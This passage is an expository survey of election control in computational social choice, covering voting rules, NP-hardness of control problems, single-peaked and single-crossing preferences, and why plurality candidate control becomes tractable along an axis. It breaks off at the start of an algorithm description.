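# Election control under single-peaked and single-crossing preferences

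## What is election control, and when is it computationally hard?

Election control is the attempt to change who wins an election by changing who takes part in it. Whoever runs the election, usually called the chair, adds or removes voters or candidates but leaves every voter's preferences unchanged. In manipulation, by contrast, voters misreport their own preferences, and in bribery, an outsider pays voters to vote differently. All three are topics in computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics that studies, among other things, how much computation it takes to run or subvert an election.

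Many familiar practices count as control. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) lists get-out-the-vote drives (adding voters), polling places that only car owners can reach (deleting voters) and new candidates who draw votes from a rival (adding candidates). *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives the example of a faculty member who hands out course evaluations on a day when the dissatisfied students are away.

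To control an election, the chair must work out which voters or candidates to add or remove. For many voting rules, nobody knows a fast general method for doing this when voters may hold any preferences. The task often becomes easy when preferences follow a one-dimensional pattern, such as being single-peaked or single-crossing. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered, say from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are on either side of a favourite. Single-crossing preferences are instead defined by an ordering of the voters.

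### Elections and voting rules

An election consists of a set C of m candidates and a list V of votes. Under most rules each vote is a preference order, which is a strict ranking of all the candidates from best to worst. Take three candidates a, p and s, and nine voters:

- four voters rank p > a > s
- three voters rank a > p > s
- two voters rank s > a > p

N(c, d) is the number of voters who prefer c to d. Here N(a, p) = 5 and N(p, a) = 4. The candidate with the highest score wins, but the rules define the score differently.

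| Rule | Score of candidate c | a | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | number of voters who rank c first | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| r-approval (here r = 2) | number of voters with c among their top r | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Borda | sum over all voters of m minus c's position | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Maximin | the smallest N(c, d) over all rivals d | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Copeland^α | 1 for each rival whom c beats head to head, plus α for each tie | 2 | 1 | 0 |

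Plurality is r-approval with r = 1. The α in Copeland^α is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1 that matters only when a head-to-head contest ties, which cannot happen with the example's nine voters. Faliszewski and colleagues introduced α to cover several rules at once. Most authors use "Copeland voting" to mean α = 0.5, and α = 1 is a system that Ramon Llull devised in the thirteenth century for electing abbots and bishops.

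The Condorcet rule doesn't use scores. It elects the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority contest, if there is one. In this example, a is the Condorcet winner. But if three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, every candidate loses to some other, so nobody wins.

Approval voting uses a different ballot, on which each voter approves any number of candidates. A candidate's score is the number of voters who approve of them. Adding or removing candidates doesn't change whether a voter approves of the others, whereas under r-approval a new candidate can push another out of a voter's top r.

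### The control problems

Suppose s has not yet registered, and a beats p by five votes to four. The chair, who wants p to win, persuades s to stand. The two voters who like s best switch from a to s. The plurality count is now 4 for p, 3 for a and 2 for s, so p wins, although five of the nine voters still prefer a to p. A newcomer like s is called a spoiler candidate. Under every other rule in the table, however, a still comes first with s in the race.

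*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; journal version 1992) turned such stories into precise computational problems. Later authors adjusted the wording slightly. In the current versions of the four problems, the input always contains a candidate set C, the votes, a preferred candidate p in C, and a budget k, the largest number of voters or candidates the chair may add or delete.

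- Adding voters: the input also contains a list W of unregistered voters, whose preferences the chair knows. Can the chair make p win by registering at most k voters from W?
- Deleting voters: can the chair make p win by removing at most k voters?
- Adding candidates: the input also contains a set A of unregistered candidates, and every voter ranks all the candidates in C and A together. Can the chair make p win by adding at most k candidates from A?
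- Deleting candidates: can the chair make p win by removing at most k candidates other than p?

These are the constructive versions. In a 2007 journal paper, Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the destructive versions, in which the chair wants to stop a given candidate from winning. They also stated explicitly that the chair may not delete that candidate, since otherwise the problem would be trivial.

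Bartholdi and colleagues counted p as winning only if p was the sole winner, and most work on control has kept this unique-winner model. Under it, a tie for first place is a failure for a constructive chair and a success for a destructive one. If only one of a's supporters had switched to s in the example, p and a would have tied at four votes each, so neither would have won. Some papers instead use the nonunique-winner model, where a tie for first place counts as winning. For the standard rules, the choice rarely changes whether a problem is easy or hard, though it changes the arithmetic of the proofs.

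*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 standard variants of control. Twenty involve adding or deleting voters or candidates, with both goals, both winner models and a version of adding candidates that has no budget. The other 24 involve partitioning the voters or candidates into preliminary rounds. The paper also proves that a constructive and a destructive problem never coincide, whatever the voting rule. A one-candidate election is enough to show this, because a constructive chair succeeds if the candidate wins and fails otherwise, while the reverse holds for a destructive chair.

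All of this assumes that the chair knows every voter's preferences and that voters vote sincerely. Bartholdi and colleagues chose these assumptions because they favour the chair. If control is hard even then, it can hardly be easier for a chair who knows less. But control that is easy under these assumptions may still be hard with less information, so a fast algorithm for control is useful in practice only to a chair with good information.

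### What "computationally hard" means

A computational problem, in this sense, is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given form. A problem belongs to the class P, and counts as easy, if some algorithm always answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Voter control under plurality is an example. To add voters, the chair registers unregistered voters who rank p first, up to the budget, and counts the votes. To delete voters, the chair takes each rival who has at least as many first places as p, removes just enough of that rival's supporters to leave the rival one vote behind, and checks whether the removals add up to k or fewer. (If p has no supporters, no amount of deleting will help.)

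The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. Every control problem for the rules above is in NP, because anyone given a list of candidates to add can add them and count the votes. Finding a list that works can be harder. If the chair may add up to 10 of 50 unregistered candidates, there are more than ten billion sets of exactly ten.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. People have tried for decades to find fast algorithms for thousands of NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any of them. To prove a new problem NP-hard, one shows how to quickly rewrite each instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one.

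Bartholdi and colleagues proved that control by adding candidates is computationally hard under plurality by a reduction from Hitting Set. In Hitting Set, we are given a collection of subsets of some items and must decide whether K or fewer items can be chosen so that every subset contains at least one of them. Their example has five items, K = 2, and nine subsets, which are all the possible triples except {1, 3, 4}. Each of these triples contains 2 or 5, and no other pair of items has this property.

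They rewrite this as an election in which the five items become unregistered candidates. Three candidates are registered: the preferred candidate p, a strong rival q, and a third candidate d. (The names p and q replace the paper's c and c′.) The voters are:

- 13 who rank p first, 12 who rank q first and 15 who rank d first (the paper's worked example has 16 for d, a slip, since the formula in the proof gives 15)
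- one voter for each triple, who ranks its three items on top and q next
- two voters for each item, who both rank that item first, one of them with p second and the other with q second

With no items in the race, q has 26 votes, p has 18 and d has 15. Each item that the chair adds takes one vote from p and one from q, and also takes from q every triple voter who likes that item. If the chair adds 2 and 5, all nine triple voters leave q, and the result is p 16, q 15, d 15. Any other pair misses at least one triple, so q keeps that voter and at least ties with p at 16. A third item would take another vote from p, leaving p tied with d at 15. The chair can therefore elect p exactly when the Hitting Set instance has a solution, so a fast method for candidate control would also give a fast method for Hitting Set. Because d prevents the chair from adding a third item without losing p's victory,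 the proof holds even if the chair may add as many candidates as they like.

An NP-hard control problem may still be manageable when the budget k is small. Trying every set of k voters or candidates out of n takes roughly n^k steps, which is 10^30 for n = 1,000 and k = 10. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for the parameter k if some algorithm solves it in f(k) steps times a polynomial in the input size, where f depends only on k but may grow arbitrarily fast. For the same n and k, an algorithm that takes 2^k · n³ steps would need about 10^12, which a computer can manage. However, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, point out that an algorithm with this running time may be useless at k = 100.

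Researchers take W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem has no FPT algorithm, just as they take NP-hardness as evidence that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. The standard example of a W[1]-hard problem is finding k people in a network who all know one another. W[2]-hardness is at least as strong a sign of difficulty. The same problem can be FPT for one parameter and hard for another. According to the survey of results in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024), the four constructive Borda problems are all FPT in the number of candidates and all W[2]-hard in the budget.

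### The baseline for unrestricted preferences

In the table below, "voters" covers both adding and deleting voters, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "impossible" means the chair can never succeed with this type of action.

| Rule | Voters, constructive | Voters, destructive | Candidates, constructive | Candidates, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
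| Approval | NP-hard | easy | adding impossible, deleting easy | adding easy, deleting impossible |
| Condorcet | NP-hard | easy | adding impossible, deleting easy | adding easy, deleting impossible |
| Borda | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard | easy |
| Copeland^α | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy |
| Maximin | NP-hard | NP-hard | adding NP-hard, deleting easy | easy |

The constructive entries for plurality and Condorcet come from Bartholdi and colleagues, and the other entries in the first three rows come from Hemaspaandra and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues collect the Borda results. The last two rows follow *Towards completing the puzzle* (Erdélyi, Neveling and colleagues, 2021), which uses the nonunique-winner model. Under r-approval, constructive and destructive candidate control are both NP-hard for every r, while constructive voter control is easy for small r and hard for larger r.

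Under approval and Condorcet voting, the comparison between two candidates does not depend on who else is standing. If p is not already winning, then some rival has at least as many approvals as p or, under Condorcet, p fails to beat some rival. Adding candidates does not change this, so it can never make p win. To make p win by deleting candidates, the chair must remove every such rival, so it is enough to count them and compare the number with the budget.

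Under plurality, the effect of adding a candidate depends on which others the chair adds, because a voter who has left candidate a for one spoiler cannot leave a again for another. Bartholdi and colleagues attribute the hardness of candidate control under plurality to this interdependence. They give a similar explanation for voter control under Condorcet, where each voter takes part in every head-to-head contest, and the effects of several voters partly cancel and partly reinforce one another.

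Destructive control is often easier because the chair needs only one rival to catch up with the targeted candidate p. Under Borda, for example, a candidate c's score is the sum of N(c, x) over all other candidates x, so a newcomer x adds N(d, x) to a rival d's score and N(p, x) to p's score, regardless of who else joins. The chair can therefore try each possible rival d in turn, adding d first if d is not yet registered, and pick the newcomers x for whom N(d, x) − N(p, x) is largest. A constructive chair has to find one set of newcomers that puts p ahead of all rivals together, and a choice that helps against one rival may hurt against another. The destructive method does not work for voter control under Copeland^α and maximin, where even a single rival's score depends on the outcome of many contests.

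### Hardness as a protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick call a rule immune to a type of control if the chair can never succeed by it, vulnerable if success is possible and the chair can always recognise the opportunity in polynomial time, and resistant if success is possible but recognising the opportunity is NP-complete. They treated computational hardness as a form of protection because earlier theorems, above all those of Gibbard and Satterthwaite in the 1970s, had shown that every reasonable rule is open to strategic voting in some elections. Since interference could not be ruled out altogether, they proposed making it too laborious. Faliszewski and colleagues write that if the chair's computation would take a million years, then for practical purposes the chair cannot do it. Yang adds, in *On the Complexity of Borda Control in Single-Peaked Elections*, that a chair who cannot work out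 how to restructure the election may refrain from trying.

The argument that NP-hardness protects elections from control is attractive but, as its inventors recognized, limited, because NP-hardness describes only the worst case. If P and NP differ, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow on some inputs, but it may still be fast on nearly all the inputs that arise in practice. Bartholdi and colleagues write that they cannot conclude that typical elections are hard to control, "because we do not know what a typical election is". Candidate control under plurality is hard only when there are many candidates. With ten possible spoilers there are 1,024 sets to try, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly.

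A chair may also accept a solution that is close to the smallest. Bui and colleagues examined which NP-hard control problems allow good approximations in polynomial time. For adding or deleting voters under approval voting, the chair can quickly find a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. No such guarantee is available for adding voters under Condorcet or adding candidates under plurality. Two problems marked "NP-hard" in the table can therefore offer quite different amounts of protection.

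The usual defence of worst-case results is that they should come first. Faliszewski and colleagues argued in 2008 that there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if it is in P. That seems right, but it doesn't show that control is hard in real elections.

The Hitting Set election suggests why real electorates might be different. Its nine triple voters must be free to put almost any three of the five new candidates at the top of their rankings. If those five stood on a left-to-right line and preferences were single-peaked, each voter's favourite three among them would have to be neighbours. Only three of the ten possible triples are neighbours, and the proof needs nine. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) took up this point in *The Shield that Never Was* and argued that for single-peaked electorates "the complexity shield never existed in the first place".

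## What are single-peaked and single-crossing preferences, and how do they differ?

Many elections are mainly about one issue, such as how high taxes should be or how far left or right a government should lean. Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences are two ways to make this idea precise. The single-peaked definition orders the candidates along a line, while the single-crossing definition orders the voters. A string such as abc means the ranking a > b > c.

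### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at them independently soon afterwards. Black had in mind groups that vote on a quantity, such as a tax rate or a price. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician ranked 70% second and 40% third. In a political election, the candidates' positions from left to right serve as the quantity.

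An axis is an ordering of the candidates. A vote is single-peaked on an axis if the voter prefers y to z whenever candidate y lies between the voter's favourite and candidate z. An election is single-peaked if all its votes are single-peaked on the same axis. The definition compares only candidates on the same side of the favourite. On the axis a, b, c, d, a voter who likes b best must prefer c to d but may put a anywhere after b, so bacd, bcad and bcda are all single-peaked.

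Two equivalent conditions are often easier to use:

- No valleys: if y lies between x and z on the axis, no voter ranks y below both x and z.
- Intervals: for every number t, each voter's t favourite candidates form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

If a voter's top t candidates do not form a stretch, some candidate outside the top t lies between two of them. The voter ranks that candidate below both, so there is a valley. If there is a valley at y, the candidates the voter ranks above y include one on each side of y but not y itself, so they do not form a stretch. A valley at y also violates the original definition, because the voter's favourite lies on one side of y and the voter prefers some candidate on the other side to y. Conversely, any violation of the original definition produces a valley.

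Under the no-valley condition, of any three candidates, no voter ranks the one in the middle of the axis last. Only the two candidates at the ends of the axis can therefore come last in a voter's full ranking, so an election in which three different candidates are ranked last cannot be single-peaked.

Passing this test does not guarantee that preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks abcd and another dbca. The ends of the axis must be a and d, and both voters prefer b to c. If c is next to d, then c lies between b and d, but the second voter ranks it below both. If c is next to a, then c lies between a and b, but the first voter ranks it below both. Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that preferences are single-peaked unless they contain one of two patterns. The first is three voters who each rank a different one of the same three candidates below the other two. The second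 is two voters who conflict over four candidates, as in this example.

### Single-crossing preferences

Single-crossing preferences come from economic models of income tax by James Mirrlees (1971) and Kevin Roberts (1977). If a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, then everyone poorer presumably does too, since they gain more from the benefits that the tax pays for. So when voters are ordered by income, the preference between any two tax rates switches at most once. Voters could also be ordered by age, education or political leaning. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexity of Recognizing Incomplete Single-Crossing Preferences*, describe the political case, where left-leaning voters prefer left-leaning candidates to right-leaning ones and right-leaning voters do the reverse.

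Formally, an election is single-crossing if there is an order of the voters in which, for every pair of candidates a and b, the voters who prefer a to b all come before those who prefer b to a, or all come after them. (Everyone may also agree about a pair.) *Map of Elections* (2024) has an example with four voters:

| Voter | Ranking | Pairs on which this voter differs from the previous one |
|---|---|---|
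| 1 | abcd | |
| 2 | abdc | c and d |
| 3 | dacb | a and d, b and c, b and d |
| 4 | dcba | a and b, a and c |

Each of the six pairs appears once in the last column, so no pair switches back. If we drew a line for each candidate through its positions in the four rankings, any two lines would cross exactly once.

Once the axis is known, we can check each voter separately to see whether an election is single-peaked. Single-crossing instead depends on how the voters' rankings compare with one another. Any two rankings are single-crossing, so a violation needs at least three voters.

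### Neither pattern contains the other

The votes abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in that order, because the order of each pair of candidates switches only once. The pairs (a, c) and (b, c) switch between the first and second voters, and (a, b) switches between the second and third. But the votes are not single-peaked, because the voters rank three different candidates last, and at most two candidates can be ranked last in a single-peaked election.

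This example needs b to be nobody's favourite, because if every candidate is someone's favourite, a single-crossing election is also single-peaked. To see this, pick for each candidate a supporter, a voter who ranks that candidate first, and put the candidates in the same order as their supporters. Suppose y stands between x and z on this axis, but some voter v ranks y below both. If v comes before y's supporter, then v prefers z to y, y's supporter prefers y to z, and z's supporter, who comes later, prefers z to y. The preference between y and z then switches twice, which single-crossing rules out. If v comes after y's supporter, the preference between x and y switches twice in the same way.

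Single-peaked preferences are not always single-crossing. The votes bcad, bcda, cbad and cbda are all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, since each ranks the two middle candidates above the two ends. To be single-crossing, the two voters who prefer b to c (bcad and bcda) would have to fill one half of the voter order, and so would the two who prefer a to d (bcad and cbad). These pairs share exactly one voter, so they can be neither the same half nor opposite halves, and no order works.

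Three voters can also be enough to prevent a profile from being single-crossing. For example, the votes abcd, bcda and cbad are single-peaked on the same axis. The first voter is alone in preferring a to b, the second in preferring d to a, and the third in preferring c to b. In a single-crossing order, a voter who is alone on some pair cannot stand between the other two, so none of these three can stand in the middle. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) describes this three-voter obstacle in general form. Bredereck and colleagues proved in 2013 that this obstacle and the four-voter conflict above are the only ones that prevent a profile from being single-crossing.

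Suppose that voters and candidates are points on a line and that each voter prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones. Such an election is both single-peaked and single-crossing. A voter prefers b to c if they are to the left of the midpoint between b and c, and a to d if they are to the left of the midpoint between a and d. These two midpoints divide the line into only three parts, so the four combinations in the four-voter example cannot all occur. Single-peaked preferences are less restrictive because voters need not agree on how a step to the left compares with a step to the right, so two voters who both rank b first can disagree about whether a or d is worse.

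### How many different votes each pattern allows

In a ranking that is single-peaked on a given axis, the last-place candidate must be at one of the two ends of the axis. Once that candidate is removed, the next-to-last must be at one of the two ends of what is left, and so on until one candidate remains. With m candidates, this means m − 1 choices between two options, so 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked on the axis. A single-peaked election can contain all of them.

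A single-crossing election with m candidates contains at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings, however many voters it has. Each time the ranking changes along the voter order, at least one pair of candidates switches, and that pair can never switch again. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the ranking changes at most that many times. (The geometric picture gives the same bound, since m(m−1)/2 midpoints cut a line into at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 parts.) Elkind and colleagues' survey shows that the bound can be reached by starting with any ranking, moving its top candidate down one place at a time to the bottom, then moving the next candidate down the same way to just above the first, and continuing until the ranking is fully reversed.

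| Candidates | All rankings | Single-peaked on one axis | Most in one single-crossing election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 29 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 46 |

The number of different rankings a single-peaked election can contain grows exponentially with the number of candidates, while for a single-crossing election it grows only quadratically. The difference is small with three or four candidates. It matters for control because a hardness proof has to encode a hard problem in the voters' preferences, as the Hitting Set proof does with its triples, and there is much more room to do so when many different rankings are available. At least one problem, a version of adding voters in groups, is NP-complete for single-peaked elections but solvable in polynomial time for single-crossing ones.

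### The median voter

When the number of voters is odd, Condorcet cycles cannot arise under single-peaked or single-crossing preferences, because the middle voter determines a Condorcet winner.

For single-peaked preferences, we order the voters from left to right by the position of their favourites on the axis. Let x be the favourite of the middle voter, number (n+1)/2, and let y be any candidate to the left of x. The middle voter and everyone after them have favourites at x or further right, so they all prefer x to y. These (n+1)/2 voters are a majority, so x beats y. By the same argument, x beats every candidate to its right, so x is the Condorcet winner.

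If n is even, there are two middle voters, numbers n/2 and n/2 + 1. When they share a favourite, that candidate gets at least n/2 + 1 votes against any rival, by the same argument, and is the Condorcet winner. When their favourites differ, say x on the left and y on the right, exactly half the voters prefer x to y, so the two tie. Candidates between x and y tie with both. A candidate left of x loses to x, and a candidate right of y loses to y. So there is no strict Condorcet winner, but nobody beats x, y or any candidate between them. For example, if six voters on the axis a, b, c, d, e have the favourites a, a, b, d, d and e, then b, c and d are all unbeaten, even though c is nobody's favourite.

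Single-crossing preferences give a stronger result, which Paul Rothstein proved in 1991. If n is odd, the middle voter's whole ranking is the majority's ranking. If the middle voter prefers a to b, the voters who agree occupy one end of the voter order and include the middle voter, so there are at least (n+1)/2 of them. If n is even, a beats b exactly when both middle voters prefer a to b, and a and b tie when the two disagree. So there is a Condorcet winner exactly when the two middle voters have the same favourite.

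The nine-voter election from the previous section, with four votes for pas, three for aps and two for sap, is both single-peaked and single-crossing. With the voters lined up in that order, the middle (fifth) voter ranks aps, and the majority preferences match that ranking, with a preferred to p (5 to 4), a to s (7 to 2) and p to s (7 to 2). If one more voter with the ranking pas joins, the two middle voters rank pas and aps. Candidates p and a then tie head-to-head with five votes each, so there is no Condorcet winner.

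A single-peaked election may have no voter whose ranking matches the majority ranking. For example, the votes abcd, bcda and cbad give the majority ranking bcad, which none of the three voters holds. The winner, b, is still the middle voter's favourite, but if b drops out, a different voter may become the middle voter in the contest for second place.

With an odd number of voters whose preferences are single-peaked on a known axis, the middle voter's favourite beats every other candidate, and no voter can gain by misreporting a favourite under a rule that elects that candidate. When Faliszewski and colleagues submitted *The Shield that Never Was*, a referee asked why elections should not simply use this rule. They replied that real elections usually have a fixed rule, such as plurality or approval, and that a rule which gives voters no reason to lie may still be open to control. The nine-voter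 example illustrates the second point, because one extra vote for pas removes a's victory and a second makes p the middle voter's favourite, although everyone has voted sincerely.

Other conditions also rule out cycles, the broadest being value restriction, which Amartya Sen proposed in 1966. It requires that among any three candidates there is one whom nobody ranks first, or nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks third. Single-peaked and single-crossing elections both satisfy it. Elkind and colleagues acknowledge that some authors therefore see little use for the narrower patterns, but they reply that value restriction leaves too little structure for many algorithms to exploit. It provides neither an axis nor a voter order for an algorithm to work along.

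### Approval ballots

Approval ballots contain no rankings, so both patterns need new definitions. Faliszewski and colleagues proposed that approval ballots are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on an axis so that each voter's approved candidates form an unbroken stretch. We would expect this if each voter had single-peaked preferences and approved every candidate above some threshold. Elkind and Lackner (2015), in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, call the condition candidate interval and show that ballots satisfy it if and only if they can be extended to single-peaked rankings in which each voter places the approved candidates above the rest. In such a ranking, the approved candidates are the voter's top t for some t, and the top t in a single-peaked ranking always form a stretch. Conversely, if each voter's approved candidates form a stretch, ranking all candidates by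 their distance from its centre gives a single-peaked ranking with the approved candidates on top.

For single-crossing preferences, Elkind and Lackner proposed a condition called voter interval, which requires that the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's approvers are consecutive. This swaps the roles of candidates and voters in the corresponding condition for single-peaked preferences. As we move along the political spectrum, voters are at first too far from a given candidate to approve of them, then close enough, then too far away again.

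Neither candidate interval nor voter interval implies the other. If three voters approve only a, only b and only c, respectively, and a fourth approves all three, the ballots satisfy candidate interval on the axis a, b, c. They fail voter interval because the fourth voter would have to be next to each of the other three. Swapping voters and candidates gives an election that satisfies voter interval but not candidate interval. In this election, three voters approve {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Any order of the voters satisfies voter interval, but no axis satisfies candidate interval because d would have to be next to a, b and c.

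Voter interval is an imperfect counterpart of single-crossing preferences, however. Suppose the voters with the single-crossing votes abc, cab and cba each approve their top two candidates. The ballots are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, so voters 1 and 2 approve a, voters 1 and 3 approve b, and voters 2 and 3 approve c. Voter interval would require every pair of voters to be adjacent, which is impossible when three voters are placed in a line. Voters with single-crossing preferences can therefore cast ballots that violate voter interval. The analogous failure cannot happen with single-peaked preferences, because each voter's top two candidates are always neighbours on the axis.

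Another approach is to ask whether approval ballots could have come from single-crossing rankings. Elkind and Lackner call such ballots possibly single-crossing. The three ballots above have this property by construction, but a longer cycle of the same kind does not. Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, a}. The first and last voters must prefer a to c and the other two c to a, while the first two must prefer b to d and the last two d to b. This is the four-voter conflict again. *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (2023) proves that no cycle of four or more voters is possibly single-crossing, but that each becomes so when any voter or candidate is removed. No finite list of forbidden patterns can therefore characterize these ballots, whereas two patterns are enough for full rankings.

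### Recognising the patterns

An algorithm that relies on an axis or a voter order is useful only if that axis or order is available, and both are easy to find when voters give full rankings.

John Bartholdi and Michael Trick gave the first method for recognising single-peaked elections in 1986. It uses a table of zeros and ones with a column for each candidate and, for each voter and each number t, a row with ones under the voter's top t candidates. The election is single-peaked exactly when the columns can be reordered so that the ones in every row are adjacent, and fast algorithms for that problem already existed. For approval ballots, the same method recognises candidate interval elections with candidates as columns and voters as rows, and voter interval elections with the two swapped. It also recognises single-crossing elections if each column is a voter and each row is an ordered pair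 of candidates (a, b), with ones for the voters who prefer a to b.

A more direct method for single-peaked elections builds the axis from the outside in. Take the votes edbca, edcba and decab. The last-placed candidates are a and b, so they go at the two ends. Among c, d and e, all three voters rank c last, so c goes next, beside either a or b. The first voter prefers b to c and c to a. If c stood beside b, it would lie between b and this voter's favourite e, which would create a valley, so c goes beside a. The remaining candidates, d and e, can go in either order, so both a, c, e, d, b and a, c, d, e, b are valid axes. If at any step three candidates need the two outermost free places, or two must go on the same side, the election is not single-peaked. The version in Elkind and colleagues' survey takes time proportional to nm, roughly what it takes to read the votes.

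In a single-crossing order, the number of pairs on which a voter disagrees with the first voter never decreases along the order. In the example from *Map of Elections*, the four voters disagree with the first on 0, 1, 4 and 6 pairs. A simple algorithm therefore tries each voter as the first, sorts the others by their number of disagreements with that voter, and checks whether the result is single-crossing. The survey also has a faster method that avoids trying every voter. It picks two voters u and w with different rankings. Disagreements add up along a single-crossing order, so for any third voter x, the number of disagreements between each two of u, w and x determines which of the three is in the middle. This places x to the left or right of u, and the number of disagreements between x and u determines how far away x is. The method takes about nm log m steps. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes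 Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) reduces log m to its square root and, in the same time, finds a small forbidden pattern whenever the election is not single-crossing.

These results depend on complete rankings, which voters rarely provide. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that if ballots may contain ties, it is NP-complete to decide whether the ties can be broken to make the election single-crossing.

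### What the chair knows, and whom the chair may add

In control problems for single-peaked elections, the axis is normally part of the input. Faliszewski and colleagues took this convention from Toby Walsh's earlier work on manipulation, and they regard it as natural because the candidates' positions on the main issue are usually public knowledge. An algorithm first checks that every vote fits the axis and rejects the input if any does not.

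An axis is easy to find, but supplying one may still matter because the same votes can be single-peaked on several axes. The single vote abc fits four (abc, bac, cab and cba), and in general the number of valid axes is a power of two. Faliszewski and colleagues caution that for some problems the choice of axis may affect the answer and the complexity of finding it. This is rarely an issue for single-crossing elections, where the voter order is unique apart from reversing it and swapping voters with identical rankings.

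The convention also requires the registered and unregistered voters together to fit the pattern when the chair can add voters. When the chair can add candidates, everyone's rankings of all the candidates, registered and unregistered, must fit it. Work on single-crossing elections makes the same assumption. Removing voters or candidates preserves both patterns, because it cannot create a valley or an extra switch. So every election that the chair can reach by adding or deleting voters or candidates also fits the pattern. Without the condition on unregistered voters and candidates, an addition could break it. For example, the votes abc and cab are single-peaked and single-crossing, but adding a voter with the ranking bca creates a Condorcet cycle.

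The assumption requires every voter to fit the pattern, including everyone in a large pool of unregistered voters. Faliszewski and colleagues call single-peaked preferences "a widely studied but extreme model", since some maverick voters will care about other issues. Later work measures how far an election can deviate from the pattern before control becomes hard again.

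## Why does adding or deleting candidates under plurality become easy?

Under plurality, only the candidate control problems are NP-hard for unrestricted preferences. If preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing, all four of these problems (constructive and destructive control by adding or deleting candidates) are in P.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Each voter has one vote under plurality, so a newcomer takes all its votes from candidates who are already standing. With unrestricted preferences, it can take votes from all of them. If four candidates have three supporters each, and one supporter of each likes a newcomer best, all four lose a vote. A second newcomer may take votes from the same four candidates, and partly from the same voters, so the chair cannot judge newcomers one at a time.

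The Hitting Set election in the first section showed this for a chair who wants p to win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues built a similar election for a chair who wants to stop a candidate c. The only other registered candidate is w, and the unregistered candidates are the m items of a Hitting Set instance with n subsets. The chair may add k of them. The voters are:

- 2(m − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 who rank c first and w second
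- 2n(k + 1) + 5 who rank w first and c second
- for each subset, 2(k + 1) who rank its items on top and c next
- for each item, two who rank that item first and w second

Each added item takes two votes from w, and each subset that contains an added item costs c 2(k + 1) votes. If the chair adds x items and they miss ℓ of the subsets, c's lead over w is

2(k + 1)ℓ + 2(x − k) − 1.

If the added items miss a subset, the lead is at least 2(k + 1) − 2k − 1 = 1 and no item gets as many votes as c, so c still wins. The chair therefore succeeds exactly when some set of at most k items hits every subset. When no two subsets share an item, the chair must add one newcomer per subset, so no fixed number of newcomers is always enough to stop a candidate.

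Dropping the budget does not help, because the formula gives c the lead whenever x exceeds k. Bui and colleagues used the same election to prove that finding any set of candidates whose deletion stops a given candidate from winning is NP-hard, whatever the set's size. In constructive deletion, deleting everyone except p always works, but this set can be about m times as large as necessary, where m is now the number of candidates. If a conjecture about hypergraphs holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than m^(1/4).

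### The neighbour lemma

Suppose preferences are single-peaked and the candidates who stand are c₁, c₂, …, cₘ from left to right along the axis. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that the plurality score of cᵢ is the number of voters who prefer cᵢ to both of its neighbours, cᵢ₋₁ and cᵢ₊₁. (A candidate at the end of the axis has only one neighbour.)

A voter who ranks cᵢ first prefers cᵢ to its neighbours. Conversely, consider a voter whose favourite is to the left of cᵢ. Either this favourite is cᵢ₋₁, or cᵢ₋₁ lies between the favourite and cᵢ. In both cases the voter prefers cᵢ₋₁ to cᵢ and so does not count. The same argument works for a favourite on the right, with cᵢ₊₁ in place of cᵢ₋₁.

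A new candidate who joins between x and y can therefore change only the scores of x and y, because all the other existing candidates keep the same neighbours. In the Hitting Set election of the first section, each new candidate took a vote from both p and q. On an axis, new candidates who do this must stand between p and q, and if there are several, only the one nearest to p affects p's score.

The proof relies on every voter's preferences being single-peaked along the axis. *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) studies electorates in which some voters' preferences are not.

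### Adding candidates along an axis

Faliszewski and colleagues' algorithm for adding candidates tries each possible choice of neighbours for p, which fixes p's score. For each choice, it looks for the smallest set of candidates to add that keeps every rival below that score. The version here merges two of their steps.

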